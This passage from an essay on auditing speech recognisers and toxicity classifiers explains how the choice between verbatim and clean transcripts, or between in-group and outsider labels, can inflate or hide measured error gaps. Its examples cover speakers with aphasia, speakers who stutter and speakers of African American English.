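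For the auditor with two style guides, the contested concept is accuracy. If the doctor needs a record of the symptoms the patient described, the clean guide captures most of what matters, and a verbatim reference would penalise the recogniser for harmless omissions. If the doctor also checks the transcript for broken-off words that might themselves be symptoms, the clean guide removes that evidence. Jacobs and Wallach would also have the auditor ask which patients would suffer if the hospital bought the system because of its score. If the hospital wants the transcript for both purposes, it is using "accuracy" in two senses, and the auditor needs a reference for each.

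## How enforcing one reference turns a difference of practice into measured error

Most audits have only one reference, even when the transcripts serve more than one purpose. An auditor who enforces that reference will count some differences of style as errors, and may count more of them for some speakers than for others. Invented examples show this most clearly because they contain no mishearings.

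### Errors without mistakes

Suppose a speaker says "I I um want to to go". A verbatim transcript keeps all seven words, and a clean (non-verbatim) one keeps the four words "I want to go". Suppose also that two recognisers never mishear a word, but one writes verbatim text and the other clean text.

| System | Clean reference (4 words) | Verbatim reference (7 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless verbatim system | 3 insertions / 4 = 75% | 0% |
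| Flawless clean system | 0% | 3 deletions / 7 = 43% |

A second speaker says "I want to go" without hesitating, and both systems have an error rate of 0% against either reference. An auditor who tested the verbatim system against clean references would report a gap of 75 percentage points between the two speakers, although the system got every word right for both. A human transcriber who typed all seven of the first speaker's words would also have an error rate of 75%. Heuser and colleagues warn that comparing a verbatim transcript with a non-verbatim one produces such "errors" even when people made both.

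The same three words cause both the 75% and the 43%, which differ because WER divides by the length of the reference. If c is the number of words in the clean transcript and d is the number of extra words in the verbatim one, a flawless verbatim system scores d/c against the clean reference, and a flawless clean system scores d/(c + d) against the verbatim one. The first score has no upper limit, while the second is always below 100%. When d equals c, the scores are 100% and 50%.

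Short, hesitant utterances can therefore dominate an average. Suppose the first speaker also says a fluent sentence of 16 words, which the verbatim system transcribes perfectly. Averaging the two utterances' error rates against the clean references gives 37.5%, but pooling the words gives three errors in 20 words, or 15%.

Real transcripts differ in messier ways. Choi and colleagues give an example from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia. The verbatim transcript has 20 words and ends "w- uh chocolate with the with the cream". The clean one has 16 words. It drops two uses of "uh", the fragment "w-" and the repeated "with the", and adds "do" to make "what else you want" follow standard grammar. Measured against the clean reference, a flawless verbatim system would make five insertions and one deletion, for leaving out the "do" that the speaker never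 said, which gives a WER of 37.5%.

Auditors usually clean both texts before scoring, which removes some of the mismatch. But rules that delete fillers and leave repetitions, like those Koenecke and colleagues listed, would only cut the verbatim system's error on the hesitant sentence from 75% to 50%. In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) tried more thorough cleaning on 16 hours of podcasts. They standardised spellings and numbers and removed fillers, stutters, repeated words, and phrases such as "you know". Against verbatim references, this reduced the error of OpenAI's transcription service only from 11.2% to 9.2%. When they accepted either the verbatim or the clean wording wherever the two differed, the error was 5.5%. Among other things, their cleaning rules had missed longer repetitions and overlapping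 speech that the recogniser tends to skip.

An auditor may be able to tell from the types of error that the conventions don't match. When Choi and colleagues scored one Rev AI system in verbatim mode, insertions rose from 2.2% against the verbatim reference to 12.3% against the clean one, while substitutions fell slightly. In the system's clean mode, deletions rose from 2.4% against the clean reference to 11.3% against the verbatim one, and substitutions barely changed. A system that was mishearing more words would probably produce more substitutions too.

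Many real systems don't follow either convention consistently. In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts. When between 15% and 85% of the training data was verbatim, the models sometimes wrote down a hesitation and sometimes left it out, and users couldn't control which. Rev's speech model, described in *Reverb* (2024), has a setting for how verbatim the transcript is, from zero to one. Rev found that readers preferred the halfway setting for captions, though such captions would match neither a verbatim nor a clean reference. A customer can therefore use this setting to change the model's measured error without changing how well it recognises speech.

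### A reference that hides a gap

Enforcing one reference can also make a gap disappear. Suppose 100 posts use a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it targets have adopted for their own use. Annotators from outside the group label 60 of the posts offensive. In-group annotators label only 20 of those 60 offensive and none of the others. A classifier flags exactly the 60 posts that the outsiders labeled offensive. Its false positive rate, the share of inoffensive posts that it flags, is 0% under the outsiders' labels and 50% (40 of 80) under the in-group labels.

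| Reference | Inoffensive posts | Of these, flagged | False positive rate | Share of all posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' labels | 40 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| In-group labels | 80 | 40 | 50% | 60% |

To measure a gap, the auditor needs a comparison group. Suppose there are 100 posts by other people that don't use the word. Both sets of annotators agree that 20 of these are offensive, and the classifier flags those 20. The false positive rate is then 0% for both groups under the outsiders' labels, and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Under the in-group labels, the two groups' false positive rates differ by 50 percentage points.

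Demographic parity compares only how often the classifier flags each group's posts, so it would show 60% against 20% whichever labels the auditor used. But an auditor who trusted the outsiders' labels could explain that difference without faulting the classifier, because by those labels more of the posts with the word are offensive.

Real classifiers make this kind of error. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that all the models it examined overwhelmingly flagged reclaimed slurs as harmful when their use was not. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of a benchmark's non-hateful statements about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs.

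Those figures imply about 125 non-hateful statements. If the benchmark had labelled the eight reclaimed slurs hateful, GLM would have had five false positives out of 117, or 4.3%, and most of the gap would have disappeared. The choice of test items also matters, because the benchmark includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentence templates across groups, GLM's excess error for Black people was 3.6 points.

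In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the group being discussed gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group annotators to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content about Asian people. By the groups' own standards, a classifier that reproduced the outsiders' labels would tend to flag too much content about the first three groups and miss harmful content about Asian people. An audit that used the outsiders' labels as its reference would show neither problem.

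A reference can hide a gap in this way only if the disagreement about labels is uneven across groups. If the comparison posts were just as disputed as the posts with the reclaimed word, both false positive rates would be 50% by the in-group labels and the gap would be zero again. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves a related result for labels that contain mistakes. A classifier trained only on faulty labels can satisfy equalized odds on them but violate it on the correct ones. But if the labels are wrong at the same rates in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the faulty labels also has equal true positive rates on the correct ones.

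Research on label noise assumes that each input has one true label. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), for example, works out how much labelling error it would take for the true gap to be smaller than the observed one. An auditor with two legitimate references cannot dismiss either set of labels as noise, but can calculate the gap under both.

A reference can also change a fairness verdict because it resembles the output of the system being evaluated. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a dataset of neck scans in which experts had outlined some of the images and a model trained on their work had outlined the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines produced outlines that resembled the machine-made ones more than the experts' own. Scoring it against the machine-made outlines raised its Dice score, a measure of overlap, by about 8 points. It also reduced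 the variation within each group, so a small difference between groups could look statistically significant. Machine-made labels favour a similar system in much the same way as a matching style guide does, although they are not a rival professional convention.

### Convention distance

Convention distance is how far two conventions' labels for the same inputs differ, whatever any system outputs. For speech, an auditor can calculate it by scoring one reference transcript against the other. For group g and conventions p and q,

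$$D_g(p,q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{WER}\left(r^{(p)}(x),\, r^{(q)}(x)\right) \mid G=g\right]$$

The distance is divided by the length of the second transcript, so the order matters. For the hesitant sentence, the distance is 75% if the clean transcript comes second and 43% if the verbatim one does. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry but handle it inconsistently. Their formula divides by the length of the transcript that suits the speaker's community, while their explanation treats the enforced transcript as the reference. Anyone who reports a convention distance should state which transcript's length is the denominator.

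Wagner and colleagues compared verbatim and clean transcripts that share all their content words. The transcripts differed by 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and by 12.1% on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. On TED-LIUM, Whisper's error was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, although it lost the same 3.8% of content words in both cases.

One estimate is that style accounts for about 60% of Whisper's reported error on AMI. This figure comes from subtracting the rate of lost content words from the WER and counting the remainder as style. The remainder also includes any words in Whisper's output that nobody said, so 60% may be somewhat too high.

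Choi and colleagues measured the distance less directly, by aligning the references through a recogniser's output. Their estimate for verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts ranged from 6.8% to 10.9%, depending on which of five Rev AI configurations they used. The distance is meant to be independent of any system, so it shouldn't vary with the configuration. Comparing the transcripts directly would avoid the problem.

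The distance limits what a change of reference can do to a system's score. If d counts the word edits between two texts, and h is the system's output, then

$$\left|d(h,r^{(p)}) - d(h,r^{(q)})\right| \;\leq\; d(r^{(p)},r^{(q)}) \;\leq\; d(h,r^{(p)}) + d(h,r^{(q)})$$

The verbatim and clean transcripts of the hesitant sentence are three edits apart. Changing the reference can therefore add or remove at most three errors, and any output's errors against the two references must total at least three. For example, "I I want to go" has one insertion against the clean transcript and two deletions against the verbatim one. When a speaker's verbatim and clean transcripts are far apart, no system can do well on both.

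### The reference penalty and the group gap

The reference penalty measures how much of this potential difference a particular system actually incurs. It is the error under the enforced reference minus the error under the most favourable legitimate one. Choi and colleagues call it Epistemic Injustice Distance. Let E_g(p) be a system's average error for group g under convention p, and let p* be the enforced convention. If B_g is the lowest average error that any legitimate convention gives the group, the penalty is

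$$K_g = E_g(p^*) - B_g$$

A group's error under the enforced reference is therefore B_g + K_g. Subtracting group b's error from group a's gives

$$E_a(p^*) - E_b(p^*) = (B_a - B_b) + (K_a - K_b)$$

The measured gap equals the gap under each group's best reference plus the difference in penalties. The table applies this to invented error rates for two groups of speakers, with a clean reference enforced. The groups' error rates under their best references are 14% and 6% throughout the table.

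| System and speakers | Error for A | Error for B | Measured gap | Gap under best references | Difference in penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean system | 14% | 6% | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| Verbatim system, A hesitates more | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 8 points | +12 points |
| Verbatim system, B hesitates more | 15% | 13% | 2 points | 8 points | −6 points |

The difference is zero in the first row because the clean reference is the best one for both groups. It would also be zero if both groups had the same penalty. In the second row, the clean reference adds 16 points to group A's error and four to group B's, so it accounts for 12 of the 20 points in the gap. In the third row, the system still recognises group A's speech less well, but the clean reference adds seven points to group B's error and only one to group A's, which narrows the gap to two points. An auditor who saw only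 that gap might call the system fair.

Choi and colleagues' data include a clear case of a positive difference in penalties, in which a gap of 21.68 points between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and speakers without aphasia splits into 13.50 and 8.18. They also report a difference of zero for a non-verbatim system under the non-verbatim reference. A negative difference is possible, but their one example, −1.37 points for a system in legal mode, is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, they give that system's gap as 15.26 points under the enforced reference and 14.45 under the legal one, which they list as the best for both groups. Those figures imply a difference of +0.81.

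The gap under the best references is not necessarily the system's "true" gap. The best reference might be verbatim for one group and legal for the other, and the gap then compares scores from different standards. The result also depends on which conventions the auditor admits. Adding a convention can lower a group's best error but not raise it, so a longer list never reduces the penalty. The reference with the lowest error also may not be the one the speakers would choose. All six people with aphasia who answered Mei and colleagues' question about transcript styles preferred the most heavily cleaned version.

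The penalty works even less well for the reclaimed word. With the outsiders' labels enforced, the classifier's false positive rate is already at its minimum of 0%, so the penalty is zero. If the auditor enforced the in-group labels instead, the penalty would be 50 points, which would wrongly suggest that using the community's own labels had harmed the community. Choi and colleagues designed the measure for speech recognition, where a lower error makes the speaker's words look better recognised. For a classifier that flags people's posts, a low error rate may only mean that the reference has the same bias as the classifier. An auditor can avoid this problem by reporting the error under every legitimate reference alongside the penalty.

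### Choosing the best reference per utterance or per group

Choi and colleagues define the penalty in one way and compute it in another. Their definition finds the most favourable reference separately for each utterance, and then averages:

$$K_g^{\text{defined}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{WER}(h(x),r^{(p^*)}(x)) - \min_{p \in P}\text{WER}(h(x),r^{(p)}(x)) \mid G=g\right]$$

Their results instead use the version given earlier, K_g, which averages the group's error under each convention and then takes the lowest average. The two versions can give different results on as few as two utterances.

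| | Enforced reference | Other reference | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utterance | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Second utterance | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The definition gives a penalty of 20 − 10 = 10 points, but the computation gives 20 − 20 = 0 because neither reference is better on average.

The computed penalty cannot exceed the defined one, and the two are equal if one convention is best, or tied for best, on every utterance in the group. The penalties that Choi and colleagues report for each group are therefore lower bounds on the quantity they define. They report a penalty of zero for the non-verbatim system, which they say holds by construction. This zero shows only that the non-verbatim reference was best on average, and some utterances may still have scored better under another convention.

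The difference between groups could be wrong in either direction. Suppose group A has the two utterances in the table, and every utterance in group B scores 15% under the enforced reference and 10% under the other, a penalty of 5 points by either method. The difference between A and B is then +5 points by the definition and −5 by the computation. The 8.18 points that Choi and colleagues report could also be larger or smaller under their own definition, and finding out would require the scores for individual utterances.

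The definition is not clearly better, though. It lets the auditor score one sentence against a verbatim transcript and the next against a clean one, a mix that no single style guide would produce. The computation scores the whole group against one convention, which is closer to the choice an institution faces. But it misses the disadvantage to individual speakers when different conventions suit different people in the same group.

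An auditor could go further and let the reference switch between verbatim and clean wording within a recording. McNamara and colleagues prove that, with exact alignment, this never raises the error. Rev AI's verbatim mode had an error rate of 8.03% against the verbatim podcast transcripts, 12.33% against the non-verbatim ones, and 5.43% with switching. Enforcing the non-verbatim reference would therefore add 4.30 percentage points compared with using the verbatim reference for the whole collection, and 6.90 points compared with switching. Switching also changes the number of reference words from one system to another, so their error rates have different denominators.

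## Speakers with aphasia and speakers who stutter

The choice between verbatim and clean transcripts should matter most for people who often hesitate, repeat themselves or break off words, such as people with aphasia and people who stutter.

Aphasia is a language disorder that follows a stroke or other brain damage. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two broad forms in *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, an earlier version of their 2026 audit. People with fluent aphasia speak in normal-sounding sentences, but some of their words are made up or contain wrong sounds. People with non-fluent aphasia struggle to get words out, omit words and speak in very short sentences. Aphasia often impairs writing and typing too, so a person whose speech a recogniser can't transcribe may have no easy alternative.

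A speaker who stutters may repeat a syllable or part of one, repeat a longer unit ("you're you're you're"), stretch a sound, or get stuck before a sound comes out, which clinicians call a block. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, point out that a speech therapist wants these events in the transcript because they show how severe the stutter is and which words bring it on. Someone dictating an article wants them left out, and a voice assistant needs only the command.

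The same person can want both kinds of transcript. Six people with aphasia told Mei and colleagues that they preferred the most heavily cleaned version, which they said best reflected what they had meant to say. Some participants who were early in their recovery or still in therapy were also interested in less-cleaned transcripts as a record of their progress. Participants wanted to be able to choose between versions. The sample is tiny and comes from one support group at Boston University, but it suggests that verbatim transcripts of everyday speech serve clinicians more than the speakers.

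### Nine hours of interviews under three conventions

Choi and colleagues tested how much the transcription convention matters on 8 hours and 58 minutes of interviews from AphasiaBank. The speakers were 29 people without aphasia (the control group), 18 with fluent aphasia and 12 with non-fluent aphasia. The researchers scored seven system configurations against verbatim, non-verbatim and legal references. Five were modes of Rev AI's recogniser: verbatim and non-verbatim in version 2, and verbatim, non-verbatim and legal in version 3. The other two were Whisper-large-v3 and CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper trained to keep disfluencies.

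Across all speakers, the same output from Rev AI v2's verbatim mode had a word error rate of 9.81% against the verbatim references, 10.46% against the legal ones and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. The table gives the error rates by group.

| Reference | Control | Fluent aphasia | Non-fluent aphasia | Gap between non-fluent and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 4.03% | 14.95% | 17.53% | 13.50 points |
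| Legal | 5.71% | 13.92% | 19.60% | 13.89 points |
| Non-verbatim | 8.76% | 26.06% | 30.44% | 21.68 points |

When each group is scored against its best reference, 13.50 points of the 21.68-point gap in the last row remain, or about 62%. The other 8.18 points are the difference between the penalties for the non-fluent group (12.91 points) and the control group (4.73). The share that remains is similar for fluent aphasia (9.89 of 17.30 points) and higher for the verbatim mode of Rev AI v3 (16.75 of 20.75 points, or 81%).

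Using the clean reference makes a large gap considerably larger, but most of the gap doesn't depend on it. Poor recognition probably explains most of the remainder. Transcribers' mishearings could explain some of it, since aphasic speech is hard for people to understand too, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

The result also depends on measuring the gap as a difference. The ratio of the non-fluent group's error rate to the control group's falls from 4.3 with the verbatim references to 3.5 with the non-verbatim ones, because the switch more than doubles the control group's low error rate. Judged by this ratio, switching to the non-verbatim references makes the system look fairer.

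### Which mode is fairer?

The reference can also change which of two systems has the smaller gap. The table shows the gap between the non-fluent and control groups, in percentage points, for each Rev AI mode.

| Rev AI mode | Verbatim reference | Non-verbatim reference | Legal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 verbatim | 13.50 | 21.68 | 13.89 |
| v2 non-verbatim | 19.84 | 10.72 | 11.27 |
| v3 verbatim | 16.75 | 20.75 | 17.13 |
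| v3 non-verbatim | 23.60 | 13.84 | 16.74 |
| v3 legal | 21.93 | 15.26 | 14.45 |

A hospital that compared the two v2 modes against verbatim references would find the verbatim mode fairer, with a gap between the groups of 13.50 points versus 19.84 for the non-verbatim mode. Against non-verbatim references, it would find the non-verbatim mode fairer, with a gap of 10.72 points versus 21.68. If the disparity is measured as a ratio instead, the non-verbatim mode has the smaller one under both sets of references, although it makes more errors than the verbatim mode for both groups when scored against verbatim references.

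The second row also shows that verbatim references don't always favour people with aphasia. When the auditor scores the non-verbatim mode against them, the gap is 19.84 points, made up of 10.72 points under the best references and 9.12 points of extra penalty. This extra penalty is slightly larger than the one the clean reference produced for the verbatim mode. A mismatch in either direction hurts people with many disfluencies more, because the recogniser's output and the reference differ on more of their words when only one of the two keeps the disfluencies.

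The one apparent exception is the doubtful −1.37-point penalty difference for the legal mode of v3, which would mean that the non-verbatim reference penalised the control group more. Choi and colleagues say this is because control speakers hedge more, so the legal reference suits them best, while the verbatim reference remains best for non-fluent speakers. But in their own list of penalties, the legal reference is best for both groups, and the non-fluent group's error is 9.96 points higher against the verbatim reference than against the legal one. The figure is therefore poor evidence that a clean reference can favour speakers with aphasia.

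These results need confirmation from a larger study. With only 12 non-fluent speakers, a 24-point increase in one person's error rate would raise a simple average over speakers by 2 points. Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals and leave to future work the resampling that would show how stable the gaps are. The overall and group figures are also inconsistent. From v2 to v3, the verbatim mode's error against verbatim references rose by at least 3.7 points in every group, but the overall rate rose by only 0.8. Any average of the groups with fixed weights would also have risen by at least 3.7 points, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations or different audio.

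Another limit is that Rev AI's systems may have an advantage because Rev's own transcribers produced the references. The group results cover only Rev AI's modes, and part of the work took place during an internship at the company. The two outside systems did much worse overall, and less predictably. CrisperWhisper aims to keep disfluencies but still transcribed aphasic speech badly. Its error rate against the verbatim references was 29.67%, compared with 23.85% for ordinary Whisper, and it did best against the legal references.

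### Cleaning both transcripts

Mei and colleagues audited six commercial services on a much larger AphasiaBank sample of 321 speakers with aphasia and 216 controls. Unlike Choi and colleagues, they cleaned the services' output as well as the reference. They collected the outputs in October 2023, so the services' individual scores are out of date.

They argue that standard audits are wrong to use only one method of cleaning, treat a varied group as uniform, and rely on WER alone. To test the effect of cleaning, they scored the services at five levels, from none to the removal of fillers, fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. Averaged by recording, the gap between speakers with aphasia and controls was 14 to 36 points with no cleaning, depending on the service. Removing fillers reduced the gap to 10 to 16 points, and the most thorough cleaning reduced it to 9 to 13.

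Of the six services, Rev AI had the highest error rate for speakers with aphasia before cleaning, at 78%, and the lowest after fillers were removed, at 20%. An auditor could therefore rank the same service last or first. Mei and colleagues write that the average error rates for speakers with aphasia stay within 2 percentage points of each other at every level of cleaning, but their table of results contradicts this.

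However, the uncleaned figures may exaggerate the effect. Amazon's service kept fillers by default, but its error rate was still 58% against references that contained them. The researchers passed the outputs through Whisper's text-cleaning software, which removes fillers, so they may have compared outputs without fillers to references with them.

The more thorough cleaning better shows how well the services recognised the words. With both texts fully cleaned and each group's words pooled, the average error rate was 7% for controls, 13% for fluent aphasia and 21% for non-fluent aphasia. The 14-point gap for non-fluent speakers is close to the 13.50 points that Choi and colleagues found under the best references. The two studies share a corpus but differ in their systems and scoring, so the near match is partly luck. Still, given both results, a better choice of reference seems unlikely to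 close the gap.

The averages also hide large differences among people with aphasia. The error rate was 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a milder fluent form, and 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe non-fluent form. Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia, although only 12 speakers had global aphasia. The real differences may be larger, because the researchers discarded recordings with unintelligible words or invented words that ordinary spelling couldn't represent.

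Some of the failures would count as errors under any convention. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing at the long pauses common in aphasic speech, and the researchers had to switch to a continuous mode to get usable transcripts. Whisper sometimes invented whole phrases. In an example from earlier research, a speaker described a viral illness, and Whisper added that they had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Mei and colleagues confirmed such inventions in 56 recordings, 53 of them from people with aphasia. That is about 1.2% of the aphasia recordings and 0.2% of the control recordings. The true rates may be higher because the researchers checked only some of the files by hand.

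WER weighs every word equally. A verbatim system that transcribes four repeated words that the reference omits therefore makes four insertion errors, the same number as a system that invents a four-word medical claim. An auditor who wants to measure invented content has to count it separately.

### Eleven models on stuttered speech

Toyin and colleagues provide the best comparison of references for stuttering. They ran 11 publicly available models on 3,430 samples from FluencyBank, a collection of recordings of people who stutter, and scored each output against a verbatim and an "intended" (non-verbatim) transcript. Such comparisons are rare. Only one of the papers they reviewed from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 had evaluated both kinds of transcript.

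The table shows the five models with the lowest error against the intended references, with their ranks among all 11.

| Model | Error, intended reference | Error, verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% (1st) | 21.95% (2nd) |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 16.13% (2nd) | 25.01% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% (3rd) | 28.30% (6th) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.60% (4th) | 25.49% (4th) |
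| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% (5th) | 17.20% (1st) |

A therapist who needs verbatim transcripts would choose NVIDIA's CTC model from this list, and someone who wanted to dictate would choose Canary. A therapist who saw only the intended scores would pass over the CTC model, because its error rate on those was about twice Canary's. The ranks change less than the scores, though, and Canary is a strong second choice even for verbatim work.

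Toyin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models produce text. Canary, Whisper and the Transducer are autoregressive, which means they produce text one piece at a time, based on the audio and the text so far. This makes them partly language models. If a speaker says "I I want to go", an autoregressive model that has produced the first "I" may give "want" a higher probability than a second "I", and so leave out the repetition.

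A model trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) estimates which piece of text fits each short stretch of audio, and usually treats those estimates as independent of one another. It relies more on the sound and less on what a fluent sentence would contain, so it is more likely to keep a repeated "I" in the transcript.

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing NVIDIA's Transducer with its CTC model, which the researchers describe as trained on the same data. The Transducer was 3.6 points better against the intended references, and the CTC model was 11.1 points better against the verbatim ones. One exception to the pattern is FastConformer, which also uses CTC but did equally well against both references. Canary and Whisper are exceptions too, with lower verbatim error than six of the seven non-autoregressive models, probably because they are stronger recognisers in general.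 Among the weaker models, one autoregressive system also did better on verbatim transcripts, and one CTC system did slightly better on intended ones.

Training data matters too. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on different mixtures of transcripts, and all the versions had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the differences between them. The architecture seems to create a tendency that suitable training can override.

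The way a reference is written can also add errors to the score. Toyin and colleagues used a text cleaner that does not convert numbers between digits and words, so Whisper's "20 percent environmental" had one error in three words because the reference spelled out "twenty". Word fragments are a harder problem in verbatim references. One speaker's false start on "bureaucratic" appears in the reference as "bur", and the CTC model wrote "bu", which counts as a substitution. Part of a word has no standard spelling, so two careful transcribers could easily differ in the same way.

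Other mistakes are unrelated to spelling. One speaker, whose intended message was "i had therapy", made several repetitions before the last word. The CTC model's transcript ended with "they they a rapi", and Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Neither transcript would help a therapist or the speaker. Part-syllable repetitions and repetitions of longer units were the hardest events for the leading model under each reference, and stretched sounds were the easiest.

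The study shows that the choice of reference can change which model looks best for people who stutter. Because it has no comparison group of fluent speakers, it does not show how that choice affects the gap between the two groups.

### Systems that let the user choose

A recogniser that can write either verbatim or intended text lets an auditor match the style of its output to that of the reference, and lets a therapist and a patient get different transcripts of one recording. Rev AI sells speech recognition with such modes. Wagner and colleagues added this choice to Whisper with "mode tags", markers that the system places before the transcript to select the style.

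They trained the model on recordings that had both kinds of transcript. For each recording, the training procedure picked a style at random, supplied the matching tags and used that style's transcript as the target. Because the tags and target changed together while the audio stayed the same, the model could learn that the tags determine whether to write the disfluencies.

In the first stage, the researchers froze the original Whisper model and trained only the numerical codes for 27 new vocabulary items, including the tags. They measured the result with an F1 score, which combines the share of real disfluencies that a system finds with the share of its reported disfluencies that are real (100% is perfect). The score rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German, even though all the verbatim training data was in English. They conclude that Whisper could already recognise many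 disfluencies but had no instruction about whether to transcribe them.

In the second stage, they also trained the part of the model that writes the text. F1 reached 91% in English and 94% in German. On the English recordings, error in verbatim mode was 4.0%, compared with 10.9% for the original Whisper and 5.2% for Rev's Reverb. In intended mode it was 9.4%, compared with 14.2% and 11.5%. Without tags, the same trained model's error against the intended references doubled to 18.8%, mostly because disfluencies appeared in the text. The improvement in clean transcripts therefore depended on using tags to request them.

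These tests don't show whether the control works for people with speech disorders. For the German test, speakers recorded 202 sentences with controlled disfluencies, following the design of the English collection. The researchers used FluencyBank only to check how accurately the model timed each word. Good results on the test recordings may not carry over to people with speech disorders. CrisperWhisper's verbatim error on the English test recordings was 6.4%, well below that of medium-sized Whisper, but it did worse than large Whisper on AphasiaBank.

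Choi and colleagues ran the closest test on aphasic speech, scoring each of Rev AI's five modes against the convention it was meant to follow. Transcripts for speakers with non-fluent aphasia still contained far more errors than those for control speakers, with a gap of 10.72 to 16.75 points depending on the mode. A style setting can give patients and clinicians the kind of transcript they ask for, but in this test it did not eliminate the gap in errors.

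## Speakers of dialects and second languages

Transcribers who tidy up speech often change its grammar as well as removing hesitations. This changes little for speakers of the standard variety, but a dialect speaker or someone using a second language may have whole sentences rewritten. If an auditor uses the rewritten transcript as the reference, a recogniser will score worse for writing down what the person said.

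### Two ways to write dialect grammar

African American English has grammatical forms that standard American English lacks, such as the habitual "be" in "she be working" and the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "she happy". A transcriber can write these forms as spoken or replace them with standard ones.

Suppose one person says "she happy" and another says "she is happy". A verbatim transcript and one corrected to standard grammar differ only for the first person, whose word error rate therefore depends on whether the recogniser and the reference treat the grammar in the same way.

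| Recogniser's output for "she happy" | Reference as spoken (2 words) | Reference in standard grammar (3 words) |
|---|---|---|
| she happy | 0% | 1 deletion / 3 = 33% |
| she is happy | 1 insertion / 2 = 50% | 0% |

Transcribers often treat pronunciation differently from grammar. Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews. CORAAL's transcribers write grammar as spoken but use standard spelling even when the pronunciation differs (Mojarad and Tang, 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*). For example, they write "she happy" as the speaker said it, but they write "test" when a speaker says "tes'".

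### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Heuser and colleagues also took their ten hours of speech from CORAAL. They compared the corpus's own transcripts with three versions ordered from companies (two from Rev and one from Amberscript) and with the output of two speech recognisers. Researchers familiar with the dialect had made the CORAAL version in several stages, with access to the whole recordings, whereas the companies' transcribers worked on one section at a time.

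All three orders were for verbatim transcripts, yet the human transcripts differed from one another by 10% to 20%. The CORAAL and Amberscript versions were furthest apart, mostly because one had many words that the other lacked. The recognisers' error rates varied by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript they were scored against. Both Whisper and Rev's recogniser did worst against Amberscript's version.

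Measured differences in style explain only part of this. According to McNamara and colleagues, the three categories that Heuser and colleagues tested (verbatim features, dialect grammar and contractions) together covered just under 30% of the differences between transcripts. If that share held for the two versions that were 20% apart, these categories would account for about 6 of the 20 points. The rest could include mishearings, typing errors and choices of style that the tests missed. Some dialect features are hard for a program to detect. For example, stressed "stay" has a special meaning in African American English but is spelled the same as the ordinary verb.

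Rev's style guide may explain some of the differences in grammar. Its instruction about grammar is ambiguous, and it then states that it cannot cover the subject in detail and that transcribers should know or look up the rules of American English. One conscientious transcriber could write "she happy" and another "she is happy", each believing that the guide required it. Heuser and colleagues suggest adding examples to the guide and letting customers choose whether a transcript keeps dialect grammar.

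All the study's speakers used African American English, so it did not measure a racial gap. Mojarad and Tang nevertheless cite it, with another work, for the claim that speech recognisers may reproduce inequalities in education, law and the media by treating dialect patterns as errors. The 5-point change from switching references would affect a racial gap only if switching changed another group's results by a different amount.

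### Mistakes in court transcripts

Some transcripts of dialect speech are wrong under any convention. In African American English, a stressed "been" places an event well in the past, so "That cop partner been got transferred" means the transfer happened some time ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that a court reporter transcribed the sentence as "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", which turns "been" into a person's name.

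The reporter was taking part in an experiment described in *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019). Court reporters in the United States are certified as 95% or 98% accurate, but the tests don't cover transcription of nonstandard dialects. The researchers tested 27 reporters, a third of the official pool in Philadelphia's courts. Nine native speakers of African American English had recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, each with features of the dialect. The reporters heard each sentence twice, then had ten seconds of silence to finish transcribing it. They said the audio was better than they were used to in court.

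On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right, according to Jones and Kalbfeld's own summary of the study. In 31% of cases, their transcripts changed who did something, what happened, or when or where it happened. "He don't eat meat" became "He's bindling me", and "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". The reporters also had to paraphrase each sentence in standard English, and they got at most a third of the paraphrases right. A few transcribed every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence.

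If transcripts of this quality served as references, a recogniser that got every word right would have an error rate of roughly 17%. The experiment doesn't show how much higher this is than the rate for speakers of standard American English, because its sentences were all in African American English and the researchers chose them for their dialect features. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026), a more recent study, compares the two using private transcription services, both human and AI. The services made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured meanings that mattered legally.

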